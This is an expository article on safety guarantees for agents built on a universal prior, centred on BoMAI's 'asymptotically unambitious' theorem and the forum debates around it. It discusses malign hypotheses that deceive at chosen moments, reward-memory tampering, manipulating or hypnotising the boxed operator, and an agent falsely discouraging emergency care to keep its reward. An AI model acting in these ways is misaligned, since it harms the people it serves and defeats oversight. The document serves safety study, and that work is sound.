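# Limit Guarantees and Early Behaviour in Agents Built on a Universal Prior

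## Background: learning from a universal prior, and four kinds of guarantee

A universal prior is a starting distribution that gives every computable hypothesis some weight, with more for simpler ones. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s as an idealised answer to the problem of induction. The task is to predict the next item of a sequence from the items so far, assuming only that some program could have generated them. Marcus Hutter later combined the prior with a planner that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, and called the resulting agent AIXI. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program computes the universal prior exactly, but AIXI serves as a mathematical model of a very capable learner that is simple enough to prove theorems about.

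Some of those theorems concern safety. An agent that maximises reward and understands the world well may find that it can get more reward by seizing control of the reward supply than by doing its task. A few designs come with proofs that their agents eventually have no incentive to do this. But a guarantee about what eventually happens is compatible with any finite period of bad behaviour beforehand, and some harm is permanent. How much bad behaviour a proof allows before then depends on the exact form of its guarantee.

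### Updating on evidence

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. The record of all this so far is the history, h. A hypothesis, or world-model, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) on each hypothesis ν, and after history h the weight becomes

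w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions, and ξ(h) is the average of these probabilities over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use this rule for BoMAI, an agent that works in a sealed room, and note that the resulting weight does not depend on the policy that chose the actions. The policy's probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Under this rule, a hypothesis loses no weight for false predictions about what would follow actions the agent never takes.

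For example, an agent might watch a lamp that shows green or red at each step. The true hypothesis, μ, gives green a probability of 2/3, and a rival, ν, gives it 1/3. The agent begins with weight 1/4 on μ and 3/4 on ν, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of ν. Each green halves those odds and each red doubles them. The weight on μ rises to 0.40 after one green and 0.57 after two, then falls back to 0.40 if the lamp next shows red.

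### All computable hypotheses at once

The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an equivalent picture in which a universal computer is fed an endless string of coin flips as its program. The chance that the first K flips spell out a particular K-bit program is 2^-K. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one.

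The prior weight on the truth, w, recurs in the theorems. For a truth that takes 100 bits to describe, w is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The value depends somewhat on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short in one language can be longer in another. The theorems assume that w is above zero, which is why the class of hypotheses has to be so large.

### Mixture and MAP predictors

There are two common ways to turn the weights into a prediction. A mixture predictor averages all hypotheses by their current weight. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) predictor uses only the hypothesis with the highest current weight. With the lamp, the mixture's probability for green rises from 42% to 47% after the first green and to 52% after the second. The MAP predictor's probability stays at 33% after the first green and jumps to 67% after the second, when a different hypothesis comes to have the highest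 weight.

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, compares the MAP predictor with a mixture in the easy case where each hypothesis predicts one fixed sequence with certainty. The MAP predictor follows the heaviest hypothesis that still fits the data, and switches to the next heaviest when that one makes a false prediction. If the true hypothesis is m-th in order of weight, the predictor makes at most m − 1 errors. A mixture that predicts by weighted majority does far better. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the surviving weight is eliminated. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the surviving weight can't fall below its prior weight w, and the mixture makes at most log₂(1/w) errors.

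If the true hypothesis is 20 bits long, the majority therefore makes at most 20 errors. The MAP predictor might make about a million, because up to 2²⁰ hypotheses can have as much weight as the true one. Hutter's bounds for probabilistic hypotheses differ in the same way, with the mixture's bound growing with the logarithm of 1/w and MAP's with 1/w itself. People still use MAP because a single model is easier to compute with. BoMAI plans with a MAP world-model, so its behaviour at any moment depends on which hypothesis has the highest posterior weight.

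Another of Hutter's examples shows that a predictor can make few errors and still make them arbitrarily late. The simpler hypothesis is "ones forever" and the truth is "n ones, then zeros forever". The MAP predictor makes only one wrong next-step prediction, at step n + 1, and n can be as large as one likes.

### Hypotheses with agents inside them

The universal prior penalises a program's length but ignores its running time. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops a consequence of this that Paul Christiano described in 2016. A fairly short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves there. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with a universal prior, and that their own physics is simple enough to have noticeable weight in it. They would then have a motive to control whichever part of their universe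 the program reads off as its output. They could make this output match the outsiders' data for a long time, so that the program keeps its weight while worse predictors lose theirs, and then make it false when the outsiders face a decision that the simulated beings care about.

In the comments on Michael Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the scenario from the simulated civilisation's point of view. The civilisation simulates vast numbers of others to learn which of them use universal priors, and for what, and then builds machinery to drive its own physics into the states that might produce output. The program specifies some laws of physics and a place to read from, but contains no instruction to deceive. The civilisation forms that plan within the simulation. Cohen objects that the beings could not find out how their world maps to the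 output, and the two did not settle how much weight such programs would have.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls any hypothesis that produces catastrophic output a "malign hypothesis", whether or not the hypothesis contains an agent. A slightly narrower sense is more useful for questions of timing. In this sense, a malign hypothesis predicts well for a time, then makes false predictions that lead the agent using it to do harm.

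Bayes' rule can't distinguish such a hypothesis from the truth until their predictions differ. Suppose the two make the same predictions through step 999,999. The rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at each of those steps, so the odds between them at the millionth step are still the prior odds. The error can also come at a harmful moment, whereas a random error would probably be harmless. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues more generally that a prior can be close to ideal for prediction and still be unsafe for planning, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary picks where they occur.

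### Four kinds of guarantee

Here, a step is "bad" if it contains the event a given theorem is about, such as a prediction error above some size, a plan based on a malign hypothesis, or an action that no mentor would take. A mentor is a trusted human or policy that can act in the agent's place. P stands for probability when the true hypothesis generates the observations.

A **limit guarantee** promises that there is a time after which every step is good:

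P(there is a t₀ such that for all t > t₀, step t is good) ≥ 1 − δ.

The safety theorem for BoMAI has this form, with t counting episodes. Since t₀ is inside the probability, it can differ between histories. The theorem gives no value for t₀, and a useful one may not exist. Ebtekar and Cohen note that under a universal prior, an agent's confidence in a statement like "all future rewards will be non-negative" can converge more slowly than any computable function.

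A **total-error bound** puts a finite cap, B, on the prediction error summed over all time. With e(t) for the error at step t,

expected value of e(1) + e(2) + e(3) + … ≤ B.

Solomonoff's theorem about the mixture predictor gives a guarantee of this kind, with a B that grows with ln(1/w). The expected number of steps with an error of at least ε is therefore at most B/ε. Only finitely many such steps can occur, so the bound implies a limit guarantee about errors of that size and also caps their expected number. It doesn't limit when the errors occur, because an error counts the same toward B at step 1 as at step one billion.

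A **whole-lifetime guarantee** promises that, with a stated probability, no step is bad from the first onwards:

P(for all t ≥ 1, step t is good) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee is much weaker if "for all t" sits outside the probability, so that each step, taken singly, is good with probability 0.999. If failures are independent, an agent with that weaker guarantee gets through 1,000 steps without a bad one 37% of the time, and through 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem covers the whole lifetime on every history, with no δ. In their theorem, "good" means that the reward-maximising part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event that has a short enough description. A mentor must have triggered that event earlier.

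A **regret bound** compares the agent with some chosen policy, such as the best available mentor. Regret is the shortfall of the agent's reward against that policy, and the bound limits how fast it can build up:

expected regret over the first T steps ≤ R(T), where R(T)/T goes to zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a guarantee of this type for the same agent. The number of steps, among the first T, at which the agent is worse than its best mentor by a fixed margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any small positive ε. Ignoring constants and the ε, that is 10,000 steps in the first million and a million steps in the first billion. The share of bad steps falls from 1% to 0.1%, but their number can keep rising, so a regret bound by itself doesn't imply a limit guarantee.

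| Guarantee | Step 1 | Number of bad steps | Timing of bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | may be bad | finite, with no cap | all before some t₀ of unknown size |
| Total-error bound | may be bad | expected number at most B/ε | anywhere |
| Whole-lifetime | good, with probability at least 1 − δ | zero, with probability at least 1 − δ | no constraint in the remaining cases |
| Regret bound | may be bad | can grow forever, but more slowly than T | anywhere, at a falling average rate |

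### Ville's inequality

A whole-lifetime guarantee needs a way to control infinitely many steps at once. Most of the work can be done by one inequality about the likelihood ratio ν(h)/μ(h), which measures how much better a false hypothesis ν has predicted the history than the truth μ has. If μ generates the data, then for every c above 1

P(ν(h)/μ(h) ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

Jean Ville proved this in his 1939 thesis. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) explain it through betting in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*. A gambler starts with one dollar, bets at the odds given by μ, and never risks more than that dollar. If the gambler bets according to ν, their fortune equals the likelihood ratio. For c = 2, the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is no better than 50/50 (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025).

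The proof is short. At each step, outcome x has true probability μ(x) and multiplies the ratio by ν(x)/μ(x). The average multiplier is Σ μ(x) · ν(x)/μ(x) = Σ ν(x) ≤ 1, so the gambler's average fortune never rises above one dollar. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching c dollars, which happens with probability p. The average fortune is then at least p · c, so p is at most 1/c. The agent's choice of actions makes no difference, because μ and ν are both conditioned on the same actions.

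In the lamp example, we can calculate the exact probability that the ratio of the rival to the truth ever reaches 8. Each red doubles the ratio and each green halves it, so it reaches 8 when reds first lead greens by three. Let q be the probability that reds ever take a lead of one. Either the first light is red (probability 1/3), or it is green and the reds must then gain two, which gives q = 1/3 + (2/3)q². The relevant solution is q = 1/2. Reds therefore reach a lead of three with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, which equals Ville's limit for c = 8. The probability that they have done so is about 4% by step 3 and 6% by step 5, so about half of the total comes from later steps.

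For c = 5 the limit is 20%, but the true figure is still 12.5%, because the ratio jumps from 4 to 8 without stopping at 5. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gap like this can come from only three sources: overshoot past the threshold, bets that are worse than fair, and money still held by gamblers who never reach the threshold. In the lamp example, the whole gap comes from overshoot.

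Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, so the inequality also applies to an agent's beliefs. If a false hypothesis starts with less weight than the truth, the probability that it ever catches up is at most w(ν)/w. If the truth takes 100 bits and the false hypothesis 110, that is 1 in 1,024. The same holds for a set of false hypotheses pooled into one, as Hutter does, with their combined weight in place of w(ν). Hutter's lemma gives a bound of 1/c only on the probability that the likelihood ratio is at least c infinitely often, which suits a limit guarantee. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that the ratio is ever at least c.

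The inequality does not protect against a false hypothesis that has more prior weight than the true one. A 90-bit false hypothesis has 1,024 times the prior weight of a 100-bit true one, and a MAP predictor will use the false hypothesis until its predictions have been bad enough to erase that advantage.

The mixture ξ can also take the place of ν. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's weight on the true hypothesis stays above δ · w at every step. So an agent that consults every hypothesis with weight above δ · w will, with the same probability, include the true one at every step. But it may have to consult about 105 million hypotheses if the true one is 20 bits long and δ = 0.01.

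## What "asymptotically unambitious" promises, and from when

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room, probably becomes unambitious eventually and stays so. They call an agent unambitious if it plans with a model of the world in which power outside the room is no use to it. The paper's title includes "asymptotically" because the proof doesn't establish when this happens. Michael Cohen posted a draft for comment in 2019, in the thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and a later note explained that Cohen suspects the agent is unambitious for its whole lifetime but has a proof only for the limit.

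### The room and the mentor

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) runs on a computer in a closed room with a human operator inside. Time is divided into episodes of m steps. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for all the remaining steps. At the start of each episode the agent picks its MAP world-model and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under that model, counting only reward from the current episode.

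Even if the agent could persuade the operator to do something that would give the agent power in the outside world, the operator couldn't do it before leaving the room. By then the agent has already received every reward for the episode, so it gains nothing from the plan. The design only works if no information leaves the room early. Cohen and colleagues sketch a suitable room, a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between them and explosives that go off if the pressure rises.

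A human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses the actions in some episodes. The probability of this is min(1, η · IG), where IG is the information the agent expects to gain from watching the mentor for one episode, and η is a constant that the designers set. Cohen explained in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a human does the exploring because an agent that explored by itself would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be "a weird cheat code".

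### Where the agent thinks its reward comes from

The argument about the order of events concerns the real world, but the agent plans with a world-model, which could be wrong. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number the operator types, and another is that it is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. In ordinary operation these numbers are the same. But an agent that plans with the second hypothesis would have a reason to influence the outside world, and might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving, that alters the memory cell.

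As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models predict every observation equally well, so experience doesn't change the odds between them. Cohen and colleagues therefore try to use the prior to distinguish them. They represent each world-model as a program with two work memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other has ℓ cells and is the only one the program can use while it reads actions and produces rewards. The program's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1.

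The true model can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized, so it needs only enough cells to simulate the room. If a program's rewards depend on how the outside world responds to the current episode's actions, it seems to need extra cells to simulate that response. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells reduce its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. If its predictions are otherwise the same as the true model's, its weight stays lower by that factor forever.

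Formally, a world-model "models" a feature of the real world if its rewards have the same distribution as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. The world-model is benign if it models a feature, such as the number the operator types, that doesn't depend on any outside-world event affected by the current episode's actions.

### The theorem and its proof

The Eventual Benignity theorem is

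lim(β → 0) P(there is an i₀ such that for all i > i₀, the MAP model in episode i is benign) = 1.

For any δ above zero, the designers could choose β small enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is an episode i₀ after which every MAP model is benign. Like the t₀ of any limit guarantee, i₀ can differ between histories. It also depends on β, because the prior affects which model has the highest weight.

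The proof has three ingredients: accuracy, an assumption about memory, and a lemma that excludes models with large memories.

A model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if, given the history and the agent's actual policy, the probability it assigns to every event in the whole future is within ε of the true one. Hutter proves that, with probability 1, a MAP predictor eventually reaches this accuracy and keeps it. The predictor need not settle on the true hypothesis, though. In one of Hutter's examples, the truth is a coin with a fixed bias, and the rival is a coin whose bias varies around the same value by smaller and smaller amounts. The odds between them can keep crossing the point at which MAP switches, so it never settles on either, although its predictions converge. Because there may be no final MAP model, the theorem on BoMAI has to cover every MAP model after i₀.

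The **Space Requirements Assumption** is that, for small enough ε, any non-benign model that is ε-accurate on-policy needs more cells than the true model, μ.

**The memory lemma.** As β goes to zero, the probability that the MAP model eventually never needs more cells than μ goes to 1.

After some episode, then, the MAP model is both accurate and no larger than the truth. Under the assumption, it would be larger than the truth if it were not benign, so it must be benign.

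### How safe is the assumption?

Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the assumption from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of learning programs on simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables in the task. The widths range from 8 and 20 units on tasks with three and two variables to 400 and 1,600 on two walking tasks with 24. This fits the idea that larger environments take more memory to model, though they don't claim it is conclusive. The support is weak because these networks choose actions, whereas the assumption is about programs that predict, and about how a model of the room compares with a model of the room plus something else. Cohen and colleagues suggest a closer test, using pairs of environments in which one contains the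 other, but had found no data for it.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the paper, notes that a non-benign model might not model anything recognisable. So a program counts as non-benign if it is accurate about everything that happens but returns nonsense for actions the agent never takes. Skipping those actions could save memory, so the assumption also has to rule out savings large enough to favour such a program over a benign one.

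In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Rohin Shah raised a related case against the draft's version of the assumption. Shah imagined a program that computes the true results of a few selected actions and returns zero reward for the rest. An agent using it will choose one of the selected actions, so whatever selects them controls the agent. Cohen replied that a program that selects actions by their effects on the outside world has to simulate those effects and is penalized for the extra computation, and that one that selects them in some other way is benign. Shah accepted that the non-benign versions fall under the assumption.

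That reply is weaker for the published prior, which does not penalize memory used between episodes. A program could simulate the outside world between episodes, select a plan, and carry only the plan into the next episode. It isn't clear that this program would use more cells during the episode than the true model does.

### From "eventually" to "always" for large models

The memory lemma can be made stronger by replacing Hutter's bound on what happens infinitely often with Ville's inequality. The derivation here is not in either version of the paper.

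Pool all the models that need more cells than μ, and choose β so small that the pool's prior weight is at most δ times the weight of μ. The probability that the pool ever catches up with μ is then at most δ. If it never does, none of its members is ever the MAP model:

P(for all i ≥ 0, the MAP model in episode i needs no more cells than μ) ≥ 1 − δ.

How small β must be depends on δ and on the true program's weight. Suppose that, apart from the factor β^ℓ, this weight is 2^-K, and that these other factors sum to at most one over all programs. If μ needs s cells, its weight is proportional to 2^-K · β^s. The pool's weight is at most β^(s+1) + β^(s+2) + …, or β^(s+1)/(1 − β), so the ratio of the pool's weight to μ's is at most 2^K · β/(1 − β). For K = 20 and δ = 0.01, β has to be about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is a penalty of 26.6 bits per cell. In general the penalty is about K + log₂(1/δ) bits per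 cell. The designers would have to guess K because they don't know it.

A small β also gives the same advantage per cell to crude models that need fewer cells than the true model. At 26.6 bits per cell, a crude model that saves ten cells starts 266 bits ahead of a true model that is otherwise equally simple, and the agent will prefer the crude model until its bad predictions have cancelled that lead. Making β smaller can only lengthen the time this takes.

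With the stronger lemma, the bound on memory holds from the first episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and the Space Requirements Assumption already covers every episode. Accuracy is the only condition not met from the start, so BoMAI is unprotected until its MAP model is ε-accurate.

The definition of accuracy covers the whole future, so an agent can be "not yet accurate" without being visibly confused. Suppose a malign hypothesis predicts perfectly for a time, then makes a confident false prediction about an action the agent will in fact take. Its distance from the truth is already close to 1 throughout the run of perfect predictions. An observer who had only the agent's record therefore couldn't tell whether the unprotected period was over.

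Hutter shows that predictions over the unlimited future converge, but gives no rate. For predictions a fixed number of steps ahead, the expected total error has a finite bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### What the paper does bound

Cohen and colleagues do give one explicit finite quantity, but it concerns the mentor. If pᵢ is the probability that the mentor acts in episode i, then

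expected value of p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(mentor policy) · w(true world)).

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty about the world and the mentor together. The two weights in the denominator are the agent's prior weights on the mentor's actual policy and on the true world-model.

The proof starts from the design rule that pᵢ is at most η · IGᵢ, so pᵢ² is at most η · pᵢ · IGᵢ. Here IGᵢ is the information the agent expects to gain from having the mentor act in episode i, and pᵢ is the probability that the mentor does act. On average over the agent's own beliefs, the sum of pᵢ · IGᵢ across all episodes can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. The true world and mentor make up a fraction w(mentor policy) · w(true world) of those beliefs, and dividing by that fraction gives a bound that holds in the real world.

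For example, take η = 1, an entropy of 10, a true world of 20 bits and a mentor policy of 10 bits. The bound is 10 · 2³⁰, or about 11 billion. The expected number of episodes in which the mentor acts with probability at least 1/2 is at most four times that, or 43 billion. The bound is on the sum of the squared probabilities, so the total number of mentor episodes might still be infinite. If pᵢ fell like i^-0.6, the squares would add up to about 5.6 while the probabilities added up to infinity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of mentor episodes among the first N is at most the square root of the product of N and the bound. For the first trillion episodes, that limit is about 100 billion, or a tenth of them.

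So the theorem limits how much work the mentor has to do, but not i₀. The mentor provides some protection early on, since the agent doesn't act on its MAP model while the mentor is in charge. But the agent defers less to the mentor when it expects to learn little, and a malign hypothesis doesn't help keep the mentor in charge while its predictions match the truth.

The agent also can't work out when its model has become accurate. The proof shows that whenever the MAP model is wrong by ε about an episode under the mentor, the exploration probability is above some positive number. The agent can't calculate that number, because it depends on the lowest weight the true hypothesis ever has, and the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

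### Is the limit result only trial and error?

The exchange between Cohen and Paul Christiano in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* centred on the stored-reward model. The draft they discussed had a prior that penalised computation time instead of memory, and extra machinery to disadvantage stored-reward models. Christiano didn't see why a limit theorem needed any of this. The MAP model loses likelihood whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's. This can happen only finitely often, so i₀ can be set after the last time.

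Cohen answered that only on-policy predictions, those about actions the agent actually takes, get tested. The stored-reward model and the intended model make different predictions only about tampering, so if the agent never tampers, neither model gains probability relative to the other.

Christiano agreed, but thought the conclusion still held. If the agent never acts on the stored-reward model, it doesn't matter how much weight that model has. If the agent does act on it, the two models make different on-policy predictions and the wrong one loses weight. So the agent can try to corrupt its memory only finitely many times. Christiano added that a bad model could still do damage by making good actions look worse than they are, but he thought the mentor's exploration would correct this.

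Cohen objected that this route requires the agent to try out unsafe plans. Cohen wanted a result that followed "from reasons that don't require dangerous behavior in the interim", and described the proof as one in which off-policy predictions become benign "without ever being tested". Christiano was not convinced that it achieved this. Many other things could cause the same kind of trouble as memory, and the theorem avoids those only because it is about the limit.

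Cohen and Christiano are each right about a different set of models in the published version. The stored-reward model agrees with the truth as long as the agent doesn't tamper, so it needs more cells than the truth under the Space Requirements Assumption. The Ville argument then implies that it is probably never the MAP model, and the agent never tries the plan that would test it. Cohen's description fits this case. But a harmful model that needs no more cells than the truth can stop being the MAP model only by making false predictions about what the agent does. For such models, the proof relies on trial and error, as Christiano said.

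Trial and error is also weak against tampering, because the agent learns from whatever number is in memory. A failed attempt counts against the stored-reward model, but a successful one would count in its favour. Christiano's argument and the paper both avoid this problem by assuming that the computer works as intended. Christiano also noted that safety in the limit is easier to get if we assume that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way.

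### Letting the mentor go first

Cohen had considered covering the early period by letting the mentor act in all of the first E episodes. In the draft's proof, i₀ was the later of two episodes: the one by which the simplest stored-reward models had lost out, and the one by which the MAP model was accurate on-policy. A large enough E ensures that the first comes before the agent takes over, but not the second, because, as Cohen pointed out, a larger E also delays on-policy accuracy. The mentor's episodes test predictions about what follows the mentor's actions, and the agent will act differently once it takes over. So the agent's model could be benign in the first episode the agent controls and then stop being benign for a while.

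Cohen gave two reasons not to worry much about this gap. The first was that during the gap the agent "has to be confused to be dangerous", like a self-driving car. The second was that Cohen couldn't think of a model that was plausibly both the MAP model and dangerous, though this was weak evidence, since Cohen had taken months to notice the stored-reward model. The comparison with a self-driving car seems too reassuring, because it fits an agent with a crude model but not one whose model has always predicted correctly and is about to make its first false prediction.

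In the published version, the Ville argument covers stored-reward models from the first episode without the mentor's help. The period before the model is accurate is still not covered, and mentor episodes couldn't cover it in the draft either.

### The informal case for early safety

Both versions of the paper make an informal argument about the time before i₀. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once someone opens the door, since the mentor can demonstrate this as often as necessary. The agent would need to know a great deal about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make an elaborate plan for it. If the agent learns about the door first, it will have no use for a dangerous plan by the time it could form one. They call this argument "hand-waving".

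The argument is reasonable for a model that improves gradually with data. The lesson about the door isn't evidence against the stored-reward model, because that model also predicts zero reward after an ordinary exit, but the memory penalty is meant to address it. Hypotheses that contain capable planners from the start are the more serious problem.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai argued that the model with the highest weight might contain simulated aliens, as in Christiano's scenario, who eventually get BoMAI to print something that takes control of the operator's mind. Christiano replied that the theorem is consistent with this happening any finite number of times, since the model loses weight each time. Dai asked for a concrete bound on how long this could continue, but added that the bound might be of only academic interest if a single bad episode could be a disaster.

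Dai also objected to the paper's broader claim that eventual unambitiousness doesn't come about by accident, and to its suggestion that "everything is conspiring" to produce it throughout the agent's life. Dai thought this misleading if aliens could control the agent in the meantime. Cohen agreed that it would be, but didn't expect aliens to gain control. A program that simulates aliens who run a good prediction algorithm, and later betray the agent, has to be slower than a program that just runs the algorithm, so a prior that penalises time should favour the direct program. Dai answered that the direct program could be much longer, because writing down an algorithm that predicts people well might take far more bits than describing a world in which somebody invents one.

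Dai's objection succeeds against the informal argument, which depends on the agent learning about the door before it learns enough to be dangerous. In Dai's scenario, the simulated beings work out the dangerous knowledge themselves rather than getting it from the agent's experience, and what the agent learns about the door gives them no reason to stop.

Switching from a time penalty to a memory penalty doesn't clearly help. The beings could do all their thinking between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, and use only a compact predictor during them. That predictor might need fewer cells than an exact simulation of the room and the person in it. If so, it isn't in the pool of large models, and the Ville argument doesn't apply to it.

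### Manipulation inside the room

Even after i₀, the guarantee doesn't protect the operator. In a benign model, the reward can depend on anything in the room, including the operator's state of mind. If the surest way to a high reward is to deceive or hypnotise the operator, an agent with an accurate and benign model will do that, and a more accurate model will make the agent better at it.

The draft called such an agent "benign". Dai objected in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the agent would hack the operator's mind if it could. Cohen confirmed that there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator, and the title changed to "unambitious". The published papers still use "benign", but only as a technical term for world-models.

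Dai also gave an everyday example, in which the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent gets more reward by saying no, because the episode and its rewards end if the operator leaves for the hospital.

Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception a dangerous failure, because the operators can find the faulty answer later, learn from it, and come back better prepared. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten damage in the outside world and has no reason to care whether the damage happens. But the agent can carry out a threat only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

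Dai was less sure that the effects would stay in the room. The agent might persuade the operator of a world view on which it deserves the highest rewards, and the operator might then spread that view to others. Dai thought it over 90% likely that hypnosis or something like it is the best strategy if episodes and answers are long enough. Cohen replied that nothing in the agent's planning selects for effects outside the room, so a catastrophe there would be a surprising accident. Cohen also suggested adding a second operator who watches the first and can end the episode, and changing the setup after each failure. Dai thought that repeated attempts of this kind would make the agent more likely to find a catastrophic form of manipulation.

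The theorem can't settle this disagreement about side effects. It rules out plans that need power in the outside world to earn reward, but not plans that earn their reward inside the room and happen to do harm outside.

Cohen and colleagues later proposed two variants that are meant to give true answers instead of merely convincing ones. In one, two agents debate in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. In the other, the operator gives no reward. After reading the agent's text, the operator states how likely some real event is, and the agent aims to make these estimates as accurate as possible. This agent has less reason to deceive, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove that it won't.

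## How long the benign hypothesis may take to win

The Eventual Benignity theorem gives no value for i₀ because it depends on which hypotheses start ahead of the true one and how soon their predictions go wrong. A rival starts d bits ahead if its prior weight is 2^d times that of the true hypothesis. In the lamp example, the true hypothesis gains a third of a bit per step on average, so a rival that starts 10 bits ahead should lose its lead after about 30 steps. If the two hypotheses made different predictions only at every thousandth step, this would take about 30,000 steps. If they agreed until step N, it would take about N + 30 steps.

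The penalty β changes the size of the head start. If prior weights are proportional to 2^-K · β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of time or memory a hypothesis uses, then

d = (K of truth − K of rival) + (ℓ of truth − ℓ of rival) · log₂(1/β).

The designers choose β, but they don't know the other quantities, and a short program can specify an enormous N.

### The lookup table

In the thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano used this last fact to criticise the first version of BoMAI's prior. Each world-model in that prior was a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, limited to ℓ steps per episode. Its weight was β^ℓ, which penalised running time, multiplied by a factor for the machine's complexity. Cohen measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints the machine's description, and the time that program took to run did not affect the weight.

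Christiano supposed that the intended model, which simulates the physics of the room and the operator, needs at least 10¹⁵ steps, and that β is below 0.999. The time penalty then divides the model's weight by at least exp(10¹²), which puts it about 1.4 trillion bits behind a fast model of the same complexity.

The rival in Christiano's argument uses the same physics but computes its predictions in advance. A program simulates the first N episodes under every possible sequence of actions and observations, and writes the predictions into a table inside the machine's description. During an episode, the machine only has to look up the answer. The table can be astronomically large, but the program that prints it is only a few bits longer than a description of the physics, plus the bits needed to specify N.

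At any given episode, N only has to be large enough for the table to cover that episode. So some table model stays ahead of the intended model until every N that is large enough takes about 10¹² bits to specify. Christiano estimates that this happens only after BB(10¹²) episodes.

The busy beaver function BB(n) is the largest number that a program of at most n bits can print before it halts. It eventually exceeds every computable function. Suppose some computable function f were at least as large as BB everywhere. A program that prints f(n) + 1 needs a fixed number of bits for f and about log₂ n bits for n, which total less than n once n is large. This program would then print a number above BB(n) using at most n bits, which contradicts the definition of BB. A program of 10¹² bits can specify numbers far beyond anything with a physical meaning.

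Christiano's table makes correct predictions, so it does no harm by itself. But Cohen included the time penalty to put harmful models at a disadvantage, and any slow model can avoid the penalty by precomputing its answers. Christiano concluded that the penalty would have no effect until long after the agent became extremely capable. He thought models containing planners with their own goals would probably have the highest posterior weight at some point before then.

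Cohen accepted the calculation and conceded the point. Cohen remembered considering precomputation, but not noticing how bad the problem was outside the limit, and put the chance that such planners would dominate at about one in five, which Cohen called very high for practical purposes. The theorem still holds, because BB(10¹²) is finite and i₀ can come after it.

### Three changes to the prior

Cohen's first fix was to penalize precomputation as well, at a fraction c of the normal rate. If the intended model takes T steps, a full table takes about T steps for every action sequence it covers, so it loses its advantage once it covers more than about 1/c sequences. Cohen suggested c = 1/20 and β = 0.9. With ten yes-or-no actions per episode, there are 1,024 sequences in the first episode, so a full table would already have lost its advantage. A program that somehow guessed the agent's actions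 would need to follow only one sequence, and could keep its advantage for about 20 episodes. Christiano noted that it would also have to guess the random part of the observations. Cohen welcomed this but didn't want a design that would fail in a deterministic world.

In the May 2019 revision, Cohen and colleagues instead measure a machine's complexity by its number of internal states, S. The machine's weight is proportional to (c₁S)^(−c₂S), apart from a small correction and the time penalty. A large table therefore needs a large machine, even if a short program could print it. If both constants are 1 and each table entry takes one state, about 41 billion states lower a machine's weight as much as 10¹⁵ steps do at β = 0.999. A table that size can cover three episodes of ten yes-or-no actions each, but not four.

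The version published in 2020 penalises memory instead of time. Nobody in the thread redoes Christiano's calculation for this prior, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal claims about the period before i₀. The table argument doesn't apply directly, because a program can use only its penalised memory cells during an episode, and a table of replies to every possible text would need a vast number of cells. A program could also store the table in its own instructions. The prior would penalise this heavily if it counted the full length of those instructions, but if it counted only the length of their shortest description, the busy beaver problem would return.

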